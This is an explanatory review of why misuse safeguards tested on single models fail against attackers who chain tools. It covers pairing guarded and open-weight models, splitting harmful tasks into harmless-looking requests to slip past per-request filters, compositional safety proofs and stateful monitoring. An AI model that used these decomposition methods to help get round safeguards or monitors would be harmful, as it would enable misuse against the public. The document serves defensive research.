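# Why Safeguards Tested on One Model Fail When Attackers Combine Open Tools

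## Safeguards, single-model tests and open components

Safeguards are measures that AI companies take to stop people from using their systems to do harm. Developers mostly test a safeguard on one model or tool in isolation. But people who misuse AI can use several tools in sequence, and a safeguard that passed its test may then fail to prevent harm.

In a hypothetical case, a woman wants to post a portrait of herself online but worries that a stranger will alter it. She first runs it through software that changes its pixels imperceptibly so that a particular AI editor fails on it. She tests the picture in that editor, gets a smeared image, and posts the protected photo. Weeks later, a stranger saves a copy from a website that has shrunk it, enlarges it with a program that redraws the lost detail, and successfully edits it in a different editor. Her test result was correct, but it applied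 only to the editor she tried and the file as it was before the website shrank it and the stranger enlarged it.

Each program in such a sequence is a component, and components used together, the output of one feeding the next, form a chain.

### Four kinds of safeguard

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes misuse safeguards as technical interventions that developers use to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. When attackers chain tools together, a safeguard's most important feature is its position, because that determines what information it has to work with.

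In trained refusal, the developer rewards the model during training for declining harmful requests. The resulting tendency is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so it is copied along with the model. But the model can base a refusal only on what a user gives it, and anyone with a copy of the parameters can train the tendency away.

Filters are programs, separate from the model, that check what goes in or what comes out. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, calls its filters classifiers. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's description of them as "separate AI systems that detect potential misuse" and keep the main model from responding. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows how separate they are, because the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong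 cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

Account monitoring uses the service's records, and much of it happens after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude gives a short safety assessment of each conversation right after responding. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1%. Because these results are measured against another classifier, a harmful conversation that neither flagged does not count as a miss. Other monitoring looks across conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on a product, put into public beta in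 November 2026, that is meant to help business customers spot misuse spread across many requests. Human investigators also work from such records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company's threat team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Monitoring covers more activity than any other safeguard a developer runs, but it is limited to that company's customers. Anthropic does share intelligence with other firms, after the fact and where it thinks this is appropriate.

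The fourth kind of safeguard is a protective change to the image itself, which researchers call a protective perturbation or cloak. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models* (2026) describes it as typically imperceptible. The person who adds it is usually the image's owner, who has no control over any AI system and never learns what becomes of the file. If the protection turns out to be flawed, the owner cannot recall the copies already published, whereas a developer can replace a flawed filter overnight.

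Developers combine safeguards in a strategy called defence-in-depth. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that combining measures across training, deployment and later monitoring strengthens protection overall. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reproduces the usual illustration of this strategy, in which each slice of Swiss cheese covers the holes in the next. All the slices surround one developer's model, so a step that takes place on the attacker's own computer bypasses them. The illustration leaves out such steps because it assumes that the whole attack has to pass through the slices.

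### What a single-model test measures

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's checks before release, describes a typical test. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests, each as a single message, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. It then measured the "harmless response rate", the share of responses that did not help with the requested harm. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% through the programming interface with no added instructions, and 99.53% on the claude.ai website, where Anthropic puts standing instructions before the user's message.

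A model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so Anthropic also sent Fable 5.1 acceptable requests on sensitive subjects. It refused none of these over the interface and 0.34% on the website.

Such figures are useful for comparing models on the same questions. Over the interface, Fable 5.1 scored almost two percentage points below its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic traced most of the gap to questions about illegal drugs. But even a simple safety score describes a model in a particular setting. The same model's share of harmful responses fell from 5.33% over the interface to 0.47% on the website.

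A score also depends on the questions and the marking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but it does not show whether Astra is safer than a Claude model that scored 94.67% on other questions. Anthropic marks strictly, and many of the drug answers it counted as failures discouraged drug use but contained too much practical detail. It also ran these tests without the filters and monitoring it uses in production, so the rates describe the model's own behaviour and probably understate the protection of the finished service.

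Testing a model with a fixed list of questions also doesn't account for attackers who try again after a refusal. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 7% on each would produce that figure. They are not independent, since a person learns from each refusal, but the calculation shows how a low success rate per request can mean a high one per attacker. For this reason, the AI Security Institute lists tests on existing datasets as only one type of evidence, alongside red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker.

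None of these refinements addresses the problem that chains create. A test of harmful requests measures how a model handles requests that are visibly harmful. But an attacker may need only ordinary work from the model and supply the harmful part elsewhere. The request for that work would reasonably be classed as acceptable, so the test would count a refusal as an error. A model could therefore refuse 100% of the harmful requests and 0% of the acceptable ones without hindering this attacker.

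Tests of image protection have the same form. A researcher tries to edit a set of protected photos with one editor and counts how often the edit fails. If the protection was designed against that editor, it is called the surrogate editor. The count applies to that editor and to protected files that have not been altered since the researcher released them.

### The components an attacker can get

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use "component" for anything in an AI supply chain that shapes how the system behaves, from safety filters to fine-tuning tools. They add that what counts as one component depends on the observer, since an outsider sees a content-moderation service as a single thing, while the people who run it see a model, several filters and a review queue. An attacker is an outsider, so for him a component is anything he can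 use as a step in an attack.

The most important open components are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run privately and alter. Hospitals and firms use them to process documents that must not leave the building. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, they lag less than a year behind the leading closed models. IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, says the report's 2026 edition finds their misuse harder to prevent and trace. This is because no company runs a filter or checks accounts when a model runs on a private computer.

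Fine-tuned variants are open-weight models that somebody has trained further on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model to handle its kind of contract well. Add-ons are smaller files that change what a model produces without replacing it. Illustrators use them to keep a character looking the same from one picture to the next.

Two image tools, segmenters and upscalers, come up later. A segmenter outlines the objects in an image. Photo editors use it to avoid tracing a person's hair by hand, and radiologists use it to help measure tumours. An upscaler enlarges an image and adds detail that the small version lacks, which helps people restore old family photographs.

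Agent frameworks differ from the other components because they join components together. They are software that lets a model plan steps and operate other programs, and programmers use them every day to find and fix bugs. Someone who wants to chain several tools can use a framework to pass each tool's output to the next instead of doing it by hand.

Most of these tools have no safeguard against misuse, and for some of them it is hard to say what a safeguard would do. A segmenter outlines a coat the same way for a clothing shop as for someone who wants to fake a picture.

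### How a chain differs from a jailbreak

Public discussion of AI misuse is mostly about jailbreaks. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) defines jailbreaking a language model as circumventing its refusal mechanism so that it produces malicious output. When this happens, a safeguard meant to stop that output has failed, and the developer can locate and repair the failure. After one jailbreak technique for Claude Fable 5 prompted US export controls, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The next technique may need another repair, but everyone agrees that the safeguard is what failed.

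A chain can succeed even when every safeguard in it works as designed. The guarded model, a capable one that refuses or filters harmful requests, receives an acceptable request and answers it. The unguarded model, which is usually less capable, complies with harmful requests and was never meant to refuse them. Jones and colleagues found pairs of models that were far more useful to an attacker than either model alone. They conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can contribute to harm without ever producing a malicious output. In a recent case disclosed by Anthropic, external testers of Fable 5.1 found no universal jailbreak but reached the harmful goal in a few sessions with the help of a second, weaker model. In the image case, too, the woman's protection worked against the editor she tried, and *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports real protections failing when the tools differ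 from those the designer had in mind.

Whether a safeguard did "what it was built to do" depends on how its purpose is defined. The AI Security Institute advises developers to begin by writing down what their safeguards must achieve, and its example is a requirement that no user can carry out a malicious cyber attack with the model. By that standard, a successful attack that chains the model with other tools is a failure, whatever the refusal rate. The requirement concerns what happens in the world, while the safeguard and its test concern only what passes through one model. A jailbreak violates the requirement by defeating the safeguard, but a chain can violate it while the safeguard still works as designed, so testing the safeguard gives no warning.

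The two can also occur together. An attacker may jailbreak one component of a chain. In that case there is a flaw to fix, but fixing it closes one route to the goal and leaves the others open.

### Why the model cannot judge misuse alone

The general argument is older than most of the experiments. In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenged an assumption they found throughout the field, that examining a model can establish whether it is safe. They argued that whether a use is harmful depends on its circumstances, which an adversary can withhold from the model. Without that information, a model cannot make the right decision, however well its developer has trained it.

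Their best example is the phishing email, a message that tricks the reader into opening a dangerous link. The text of such an email may say that a project deadline is near and that the details are attached, as many ordinary work emails do. The attachment or the web page behind the link makes it an attack, and the model that writes the text never receives either. The model could therefore be made to refuse all phishing emails only if it refused to write emails at all. Disinformation works similarly in their account, since a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news and add the misleading frame himself. A model without the context will help with some misuse and turn away some people who meant no harm.

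Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish this from jailbreaks, which they regard as potentially fixable. They make exceptions for content that is wrong however it is used, above all AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which a model can refuse to produce without further facts. They had at first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that the model lacks information about whether the person consented. A developer can still have its model refuse all nudity, and many do. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restriction is acceptable, whereas nobody would accept a model that refused to write any emails.

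*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts much of this but objects to the blanket claim. It argues that some interventions make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that it takes skill to tell which. The original essay also allows exceptions, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest.

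A stronger challenge is that models have since become better at using context to judge risk. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor in severe scenarios where the risk emerges from the broader context rather than from an explicit request. A model that is given more of a job has more context for recognising the risk, so the phishing example is somewhat weaker when the same model also builds the web page.

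But this helps only with context that reaches the model, and the attacker can withhold it. Engineers in older fields fix the context first. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that engineers assess a self-driving car for stated roads, speed limits and weather, while work on frontier models typically considers factors beyond any specific application. Neumann and Singh, who cite the claim that safety is not a model property, add that components can amplify or cancel one another's effects, so checking each one separately would miss some harms even if every check were perfect. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. For chains, their argument has the narrower consequence that the fact that would justify a refusal often exists only in a later step, on a machine that the developer of the guarded model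 neither runs nor observes.

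## Why two safe models can be unsafe together

Many harmful tasks have a difficult part and a part that a well-behaved model will refuse to do. A guarded model has the ability to do the task but refuses, while an unguarded model agrees but gets the difficult part wrong. Testing each model alone will correctly show that both fail. But if the difficult part is harmless in itself and the harmful part is easy, an attacker can use the guarded model for the difficult part and the unguarded model for the rest.

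An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the guarded model completes the difficult part of a task 90% of the time and complies with the harmful part 1% of the time, while the unguarded model completes the difficult part 5% of the time and the harmful part 80% of the time. If success on one part does not affect success on the other, the guarded model alone succeeds in 0.9% of tasks (0.90 × 0.01) and the unguarded model alone in 4% (0.05 × 0.80). An attacker who uses the guarded model for the difficult part and the unguarded model for the harmful part succeeds in 72% (0.90 × 0.80).

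Even if the guarded model always refused the harmful part, the combined rate would still be 72%, because the attacker asks it only for the harmless part.

The guarded model adds less when the unguarded one is more capable. If the unguarded model could do the difficult part 85% of the time, it would succeed alone in 68% of tasks. The pair would still succeed in 72%, so the guarded model would add only four percentage points. Some tasks can't be divided this way. When the difficult step is itself plainly harmful, the guarded model refuses it, and the attacker has to rely on the unguarded model alone.

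Jones and colleagues credit part of this argument to Glukhov and colleagues, who had already argued in 2023 that no refusal mechanism can ensure safety, because an attacker can assemble some harmful results entirely from harmless answers. If the attacker has only a single guarded model, every piece has to be harmless. Adding an unguarded model lets the attacker include harmful pieces, as long as they are easy, which makes many more tasks possible.

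### The threat model

A threat model defines what an attacker has and what counts as success. Jones and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) wrote theirs for an attacker with several models.

The attacker has a set of models, M. Each model m in the set turns a prompt x into an output o = m(x). There is a yes/no test r, where r(o) = 1 if the output is what the attacker wants, such as a working malicious script, and r(o) = 0 otherwise. The attacker also keeps a record, τ, of every model he has used so far, what he asked it and what it answered. At turn n he looks at the record and chooses a model and a prompt:

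a(M, τ, r) = (xₙ, mₙ)

He wins if the resulting output passes the test. If it doesn't, he tries again, and after N unsuccessful rounds he has failed.

When M contains only one model, the attacker can choose only the prompt, and the definition describes an ordinary single-model test with up to N attempts. Adding copies of the same model doesn't change this. The usual test is therefore a special case of this definition, in which the evaluator excludes everything else the attacker has.

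Access to more models can never hurt the best possible attacker, since he can ignore the ones he doesn't need. His success rate with one model is therefore the minimum he can achieve with that model and others. The definition doesn't determine how much higher the combined rate is, so researchers have to measure it in experiments.

The definition would be meaningless without a limit on the attacker's own skill. Someone who can write a malicious script himself could have any model copy it out. The copy would pass the test, so every model would count as open to misuse, alone or in combination. Jones and colleagues therefore assume a bounded attacker, which they consider realistic in two situations. The first is automation, where a person who wants thousands of outputs has to settle on a strategy in advance and cannot do the work by hand each time. The second is a future in which models produce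 things that no human could. Their experiments are mainly about automation, so the simulated attacker follows a fixed procedure and does not adjust when a step goes badly.

### Vulnerable code

An attacker who uses two models also splits the task, a step researchers call decomposition, and the splitting alone might explain the attack's success. Jones and colleagues therefore ran two baselines that each used one model. In the "single-shot" baseline, the model received the whole task in one request. In the "single-model decomposition" baseline, they split the task but gave every part to the same model. If a pair of models beats both baselines, the second model has contributed something beyond the splitting.

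In the largest experiment, the attacker wanted a program that did a stated job but also contained a deliberate security flaw he could exploit once other people were using it. Claude 3 Opus wrote 100 programming questions at the level of an advanced class and listed three possible flaws for each, for a total of 300 cases. GPT-4, which was not among the models under test, counted an output as a success only if it did the job as written and had the flaw.

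Jones and colleagues paired three guarded models, Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus (from least to most capable), with five open-weight models. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

| Open-weight model | Alone, one request | Alone, split task | With Haiku | With Sonnet | With Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
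| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 39.0 | 39.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 42.0 | 40.0 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 31.3 |

Sonnet and Opus never succeeded alone, and Haiku reached 3% at best. Llama 2 70B paired with Opus succeeded in 43% of cases, although neither model had exceeded about 3% alone. This was the largest gain among the fifteen pairs. Across all fifteen, the combined success rate averaged 25%, compared with about 11% for the open-weight models' best results alone.

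The refusal rates help check whether ability and willingness explain the result. Jones and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it did not begin like a program, which is a crude but adequate measure here. Llama 2 70B refused 46% of the time when given the whole task in one request. When it worked through the split task alone, it refused only 3% of the time but succeeded in only 3.3% of cases, because it was willing but not capable enough. When Opus did the difficult part, Llama refused 1.7% of the time and the pair succeeded in 42.7% of cases. Llama's willingness hardly changed between the last two arrangements, so nearly all of the improvement came from Opus's ability.

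Llama 2 13B failed for the other reason, refusing between 84% and 97% of the time in every arrangement. Its success rate did not exceed 4% with any partner. Anyone can download this model, but the version its developer released was still guarded in practice.

The bottom two rows of the table fit the argument less well. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B each produced working, flawed code in about a quarter of cases with no help. It is a stretch to call such a model safe, so these pairs are not really combinations of safe models, whatever the paper's title. Mistral still gained a lot from Opus. Mixtral did not: it scored 25.3% alone and 24.3% with Haiku, and even its six-point gain with Opus could be chance. (The slight loss with Haiku does not contradict the point that a larger set can never hurt the best attacker. The best attacker would have noticed that Haiku was no use and dropped it, but the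 simulated one had to follow his recipe.)

Jones and colleagues report a margin of error of about three points on most of the larger figures. They calculate it as if the 300 cases were independent, but each programming question appears three times, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater. The extra uncertainty matters for Mixtral's six-point difference but not for Llama 2 70B's, which is forty points.

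### Images, hacking scripts and manipulation

The image experiment paired DALL-E 3, a guarded model from OpenAI, with Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open-weight model. The attacker wanted a convincing picture of a nude adult doing a specified activity. The captions described generic people, so the experiment tested whether a company's ban on explicit images holds up rather than what happens to a real person's photograph.

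For activities in unrealistic settings, such as eating lunch in space, the pair succeeded in 30% of 100 cases. Stable Diffusion alone succeeded in 2%, with or without splitting the task, and DALL-E 3 alone in none. The gap was smaller for everyday activities, 14% against 4%. The pair's highest rate was 54%, for yoga on a beach, but splitting the task raised Stable Diffusion's own rate there from 0% to 12%, so the second model accounts for 42 of the 54 points. DALL-E 3 has no split baseline because it could not edit pictures through OpenAI's interface at the time.

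The researchers labelled the images themselves instead of using an AI judge, in shuffled order and without knowing how each one was made. An image counted as a success only if it was high quality and showed both nudity and the right activity. Stable Diffusion usually failed on quality or ignored part of the caption, which again suggests that it lacked the ability.

For hacking scripts, Jones and colleagues used 130 tasks that Claude 3 Opus had written. The weaker model decided how to divide the work, which a person had done in the code and image experiments. It proposed harmless tasks related to the harmful one, and the guarded model solved them. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded in 14 tasks (11%) alone and 28 (22%) with Opus, while Opus alone succeeded in 1.5%. The improvement over Mixtral alone is probably real, but much less certain than the one for vulnerable code. Mistral 7B went from three successes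 alone to eight at best, too few to support a conclusion.

The same experiment showed a weakness in a guarded model working alone. Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in 4% of the hacking tasks when it received them whole and in 11% when it worked through the split version by itself, because its refusal rate fell from 85% to about 50%. That made it as successful as Mixtral alone. An evaluator could have found this weakness by testing Haiku by itself on split tasks.

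The last experiment, on political manipulation, gives the weakest support for the claim about combinations. The attacker had to write tweets that would catch a particular user's interest and make the user think worse of a particular politician. To avoid manipulating real people, Jones and colleagues had GPT-4 predict each user's reaction from past tweets. Mistral 7B succeeded 47.3% of the time with a single request, 68.0% when it split the task by itself, and 71.7% with help from Claude 3 Opus, which never succeeded alone. Splitting the task accounts for about 21 of the 24 points gained, and the remaining difference is within the margin of error.

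When each tweet had to work on two users at once, splitting the task raised the rate from 17.7% to 25.3%, and adding the second model raised it to 33.7%, so each contributed about eight points. Jones and colleagues say the benefit of combining grew from 5% on the easier version to 33% on this one, but these are relative improvements over the split baseline. They infer that a second model matters more as tasks get harder. That fits the argument about ability, since a guarded model has little to add on an easy task, but two versions of one task are thin evidence for a general rule.

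### How far the results can be trusted

Language models wrote almost all of the tasks, and Jones and colleagues concede that these vary less than tasks written by people would. They did not use human experts as judges because of the cost, as the vulnerable-code experiment alone produced 12,000 outputs. They also report that even some of them struggled to assess the code without help from a language model. GPT-4 assessed the programs by reading them, so a script it judged correct may still fail when run.

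An inaccurate judge would distort the comparison only if it favoured pairs over single models. Jones and colleagues think this unlikely, because the same weak model wrote the final script in the hacking experiment with or without a guarded partner, and because human judges found the same pattern in the image experiment. This is convincing evidence that pairs succeed more often than single models, but less convincing evidence of how much more often, so 43% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a real attacker with these models would succeed.

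The manipulation results deserve the most caution. The tweet histories came from accounts run by a Russian disinformation operation, so GPT-4 was simulating the opinions of invented people.

It is also unclear whether combining models was the easiest way to misuse them. Jones and colleagues made only weak attempts to jailbreak the Claude models, and they say better jailbreaks might have beaten the combinations on some tasks. They argue that the comparison still holds for an attacker of fixed skill, and that combinations would work even if jailbreaking became impossible. However, their attacker never adapted to the models' outputs, so a more flexible attacker could have done better with the same pairs.

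All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, but later work supports the main finding. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with 2026 models, though the gain depended on the strength of the unguarded model and disappeared for some pairs. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found a nearly complete split between ability and willingness. A weak model refused none of 253 harmful tasks but completed none, while six more capable agents refused between 88% and 96%. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning an open-weight model on a guarded model's harmless answers can also make the open-weight model more dangerous on its own.

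Jones and colleagues predicted that the risk from combinations would grow as both kinds of model improved. The evidence mostly supports this for the guarded model. Four of the five open-weight models in the vulnerable-code experiment did best with Opus, the strongest partner, and Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* that larger answering models within a family can make the combined result more harmful. A better unguarded model also makes the attacker more dangerous overall, but it makes him less dependent on the guarded one, as Mixtral's results suggest. The problem for developers of guarded models is worst when the unguarded model can complete the task with the guarded model's help but not alone.

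### Spera's proof

The experiments show that particular pairs of models can do what neither could do alone. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, sets out to prove that checking components separately can never rule this out. The paper covers AI agent systems in general and contains no experiments on misuse.

In Spera's framework, a capability is anything a component can do, such as searching for flights. Rules specify which capabilities unlock others, and a rule may require several at once. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything you get by starting with A and applying the rules until nothing new appears. Some capabilities are forbidden, and a set is safe if its closure contains none of them.

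The proof uses only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together unlock f. The capability f is forbidden. An agent with only u₁ cannot use the rule, so cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe. The same is true of an agent with only u₂. But combining the two safe sets gives cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe because it contains f.

In the vulnerable-code experiment, u₁ would be the ability to write a sound program, u₂ the willingness to add a flaw, and f a working program with a hidden flaw.

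Two safe agents can be unsafe together only if some rule requires more than one capability at once. If every rule had a single precondition, anything the two agents reached together would trace back, step by step, to one starting capability. The agent with that capability could have reached the same result alone, so testing the agents separately would have been enough.

In Spera's longer example, planning a trip to Paris, one missing capability blocks many others. One agent understands what the customer wants, can search for flights and hotels, and can check visa requirements, but it can't compare prices without the customer's profile. Another agent has the profile but can't do anything more with it. Together they can compare prices, which lets them book the hotel and, since the visa check is done, the flight. The bookings make possible an itinerary, insurance, local recommendations and finally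 a discounted package. The pair ends up with all twelve capabilities in the example, seven of which neither agent could reach alone. If the company had forbidden its agents to make bookings, testing each agent separately would not have revealed that the pair could make them.

### How common joint dependencies are

The proof shows that such cases can exist, but not how often they occur. To estimate this, Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public datasets and found at least one joint dependency in 42.6% of them. The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

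The 42.6% figure means that work with software tools commonly requires several things at once. Because the tasks were ordinary ones, it doesn't show that any combinations are dangerous. For ToolBench, an automatic rule identified the dependencies, and two people checked a tenth of the sample with good but imperfect agreement. The same team processed both datasets, and Spera lists the results of a replication on two further datasets as pending. Spera did not measure the number that would matter for misuse, which is the share of harmful goals that require several components, none of which is enough alone.

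Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* because they counted unsafe results. They studied agents that update their own instructions, memory and tools as they work. In their illustration, one update adds Bob to a group of authorised users, and another adds a bank account to the records that group can open. Either update is fine alone, but together they let Bob open the account.

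The researchers paired only updates that had proved safe and useful by themselves. Of these pairs, 43 led the agent to do something unsafe: 22 of 157 eligible pairs in one test set (14%), 2 of 11 in another and 19 of 1,243 in the third (1.5%). They also found 18 unsafe sets of three updates that testing in pairs would have missed, because every single update and every pair within each set was safe.

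The tests involved no attacker and all used one underlying model, so these rates do not carry over to misuse. But the researchers checked each agent's actions to confirm that the failure came from the interaction. The triples in particular show that Spera's kind of failure occurs in working software without anyone designing it.

### Finding the dangerous sets

Spera also considers how hard it is to identify the dangerous combinations. A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if it loses any one of its members. Spera presents a proof that deciding whether a given set is minimal in this sense is "coNP-complete", which puts it in a class of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast general solution.

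That result conflicts with the fast procedure for computing closures given in the same paper. To check a set of ten capabilities, one can compute eleven closures. The closure of the whole set must contain something forbidden, and the closures of the ten subsets that each leave out one capability must not. Smaller subsets need no check, because Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set is safe. Since all eleven computations are quick, the hardness claim cannot be right unless the whole class of supposedly hard problems is easy.

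Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be hard because there may be an enormous number of them. For example, 31 rules fully describe an attack with ten steps and three interchangeable tools for each step: 30 that match a tool to a step, and one that requires all ten steps. Yet 3¹⁰, or 59,049, minimal sets of tools can complete the attack. If a developer managed to withdraw one of the tools, 39,366 of those sets would remain. The number of sets matters because Spera proposes to compute the list once, in advance, and then check each new group of agents against it.

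### What the theorem adds to practice

Spera concedes that the underlying fact is "not a new mathematical observation". Logicians have known since the 1970s that rules with several preconditions behave this way, and security engineers have long studied how someone can combine two modest permissions into a powerful one. Spera claims only to have given the idea a precise form for AI agents. (The paper also discloses a provisional patent on the methods, and its author works for a company, Minerva CQ, so there is a commercial interest in their adoption.)

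Jones and colleagues had already found a real pair of models that succeeds where both fail alone, which is enough to refute the idea that separate tests guarantee joint safety. The theorem therefore adds little for a developer who wants to know whether a guarded model is safe to release, but it does clarify what separate tests leave out. Testing u₁ or u₂ more thoroughly would not have revealed the danger, because it lies in the rule that connects them.

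The procedure for computing closures works out the consequences of known rules, so someone has to write the rules down first. A company that runs its own agents can make a reasonable attempt, since it knows which tools they have and what each tool requires. For misuse, the rules are mostly unknown. It took an experiment to discover that Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus together produced flawed code 43% of the time, while Llama 2 13B and Opus did so only 4% of the time.

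The framework also leaves out much of what the experiments measured. It treats a capability as either present or absent, so it has no natural way to represent Mistral 7B, which wrote flawed code 24% of the time alone and 50% of the time with Opus. Spera leaves a probabilistic version to future research. The framework also assumes that agents never lose capabilities, whereas many safeguards are meant to take something away, for instance by closing the account of a user who has begun to assemble an attack.

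The idea of joint requirements has been more useful for deciding what a defender should track. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes a detector that keeps an inventory of the components each user has obtained across separate conversations, such as a fake login page or code for sending bulk email. Experts list the components that each type of attack requires, and the detector flags a user whose inventory covers a large enough share of any list. The detector never removes components from the inventory, so a user cannot hide one with many innocent conversations afterwards. It depends on the experts having thought of the attack, and like other account monitoring, it misses whatever the user did on his own computer.

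## Harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests

A filter that judges one request at a time has to treat everyone who sends the same request alike. Suppose 10,000 people ask a service for the same piece of code in a year, and one of them wants it for an attack. The filter can only allow all of the requests or block all of them, because the attacker's request is the same as the others.

An attacker who splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests differs from an honest user in what else he asks for and what he does with the answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI report about people who applied for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as honest applicants do, so the scheme became visible only to someone who compared many requests. A detector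 that judges a user's requests together over time is called a stateful monitor, where "state" means what a system remembers.

### How harmless answers add up

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2025) formalizes this problem mathematically. Its attacker, called an "inferential adversary", wants to learn something and benefits from any answer that brings him closer to knowing it. Unlike someone attempting a jailbreak, he does not need a forbidden output.

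To measure what he gains, they give an attacking model a multiple-choice question and record its confidence in the correct option, p before it consults the guarded model and p′ afterwards. The leakage is

L = p′ × log(p′ / p)

The logarithm measures how many times larger the confidence has become, and multiplying by p′ gives less weight to increases that still leave the attacker knowing little. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the first counts as 1.98 and the second as 0.02.

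A developer might respond by capping the leakage of each answer at some small amount, ε. Glukhov and colleagues prove that this limits the total leakage over k separate conversations to at most kε, plus a term for any dependence between the answers. With a cap of 0.05 and forty independent answers, the total is only guaranteed to stay below 2.0, which leaves room for a rise from 10% to 90% even if every answer stays within the cap.

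Lowering the cap hurts honest users. A second theorem sets an upper limit on how much anyone can learn from a service with such a cap, and that limit is high only where useful knowledge can be separated from harmful knowledge. Often the two can't be separated. For example, a parent who wants to know which cleaning products are dangerous to mix needs the same fact as someone who intends to mix them.

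Glukhov and colleagues compare this with the history of data privacy. Organisations once assumed that removing names from datasets made people anonymous, until researchers identified individuals by combining several sources. The field then turned to differential privacy, which adds random noise to published results to limit what they reveal about any one person. The comparison explains well why checking items separately fails, but the remedy is harder to apply to a model's outputs. An average is still useful with a little noise, but a program with random errors may not run. The developer would also need a list of forbidden questions and an estimate of what attackers already know.

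In experiments by Glukhov and colleagues, small attacking models got more information from guarded models by splitting questions than by using a standard jailbreak, and they triggered filters less often. The questions came from WMDP, a public collection about hazardous biology, chemistry and computing, and the researchers kept only those that at least one safety filter flagged. Brown and colleagues object that leading models answer WMDP questions when asked directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of them. An attacker gains nothing by splitting a question that the model would answer anyway, so a convincing test needs questions that models refuse.

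### Measuring uplift

Brown and colleagues define uplift as the attacker's success rate on a set of tasks T when he uses the guarded model, minus the success rate of his own unguarded model on the same tasks:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

The subtraction matters because many misuse tests are easy. Brown and colleagues used a simple jailbreak on one popular benchmark, and most of the models they tried scored above 80% on its chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks. A high score there is therefore little evidence of what a stronger model contributes.

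For the test to measure uplift, each question had to meet three conditions. The unguarded model had to fail it, or the attacker would need no help. A guarded model had to refuse it when asked directly, or there would be no safeguard to bypass. And a strong model that didn't refuse had to be able to answer it, or failure would show only that the question was impossible.

Few questions met all three criteria. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 generate 4,800 candidates. Three strong models that were willing to answer agreed on the answer to 4,042 of them, and Claude models refused 1,227 of those. Only 50 biology questions, about 1% of the original pool, were also too hard for the unguarded models. (An appendix gives a total of 7,500 candidates over three rounds, which would make the share smaller.) No expert confirmed the answers. An answer counted as correct if the three models agreed on it,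 even if they had all made the same mistake.

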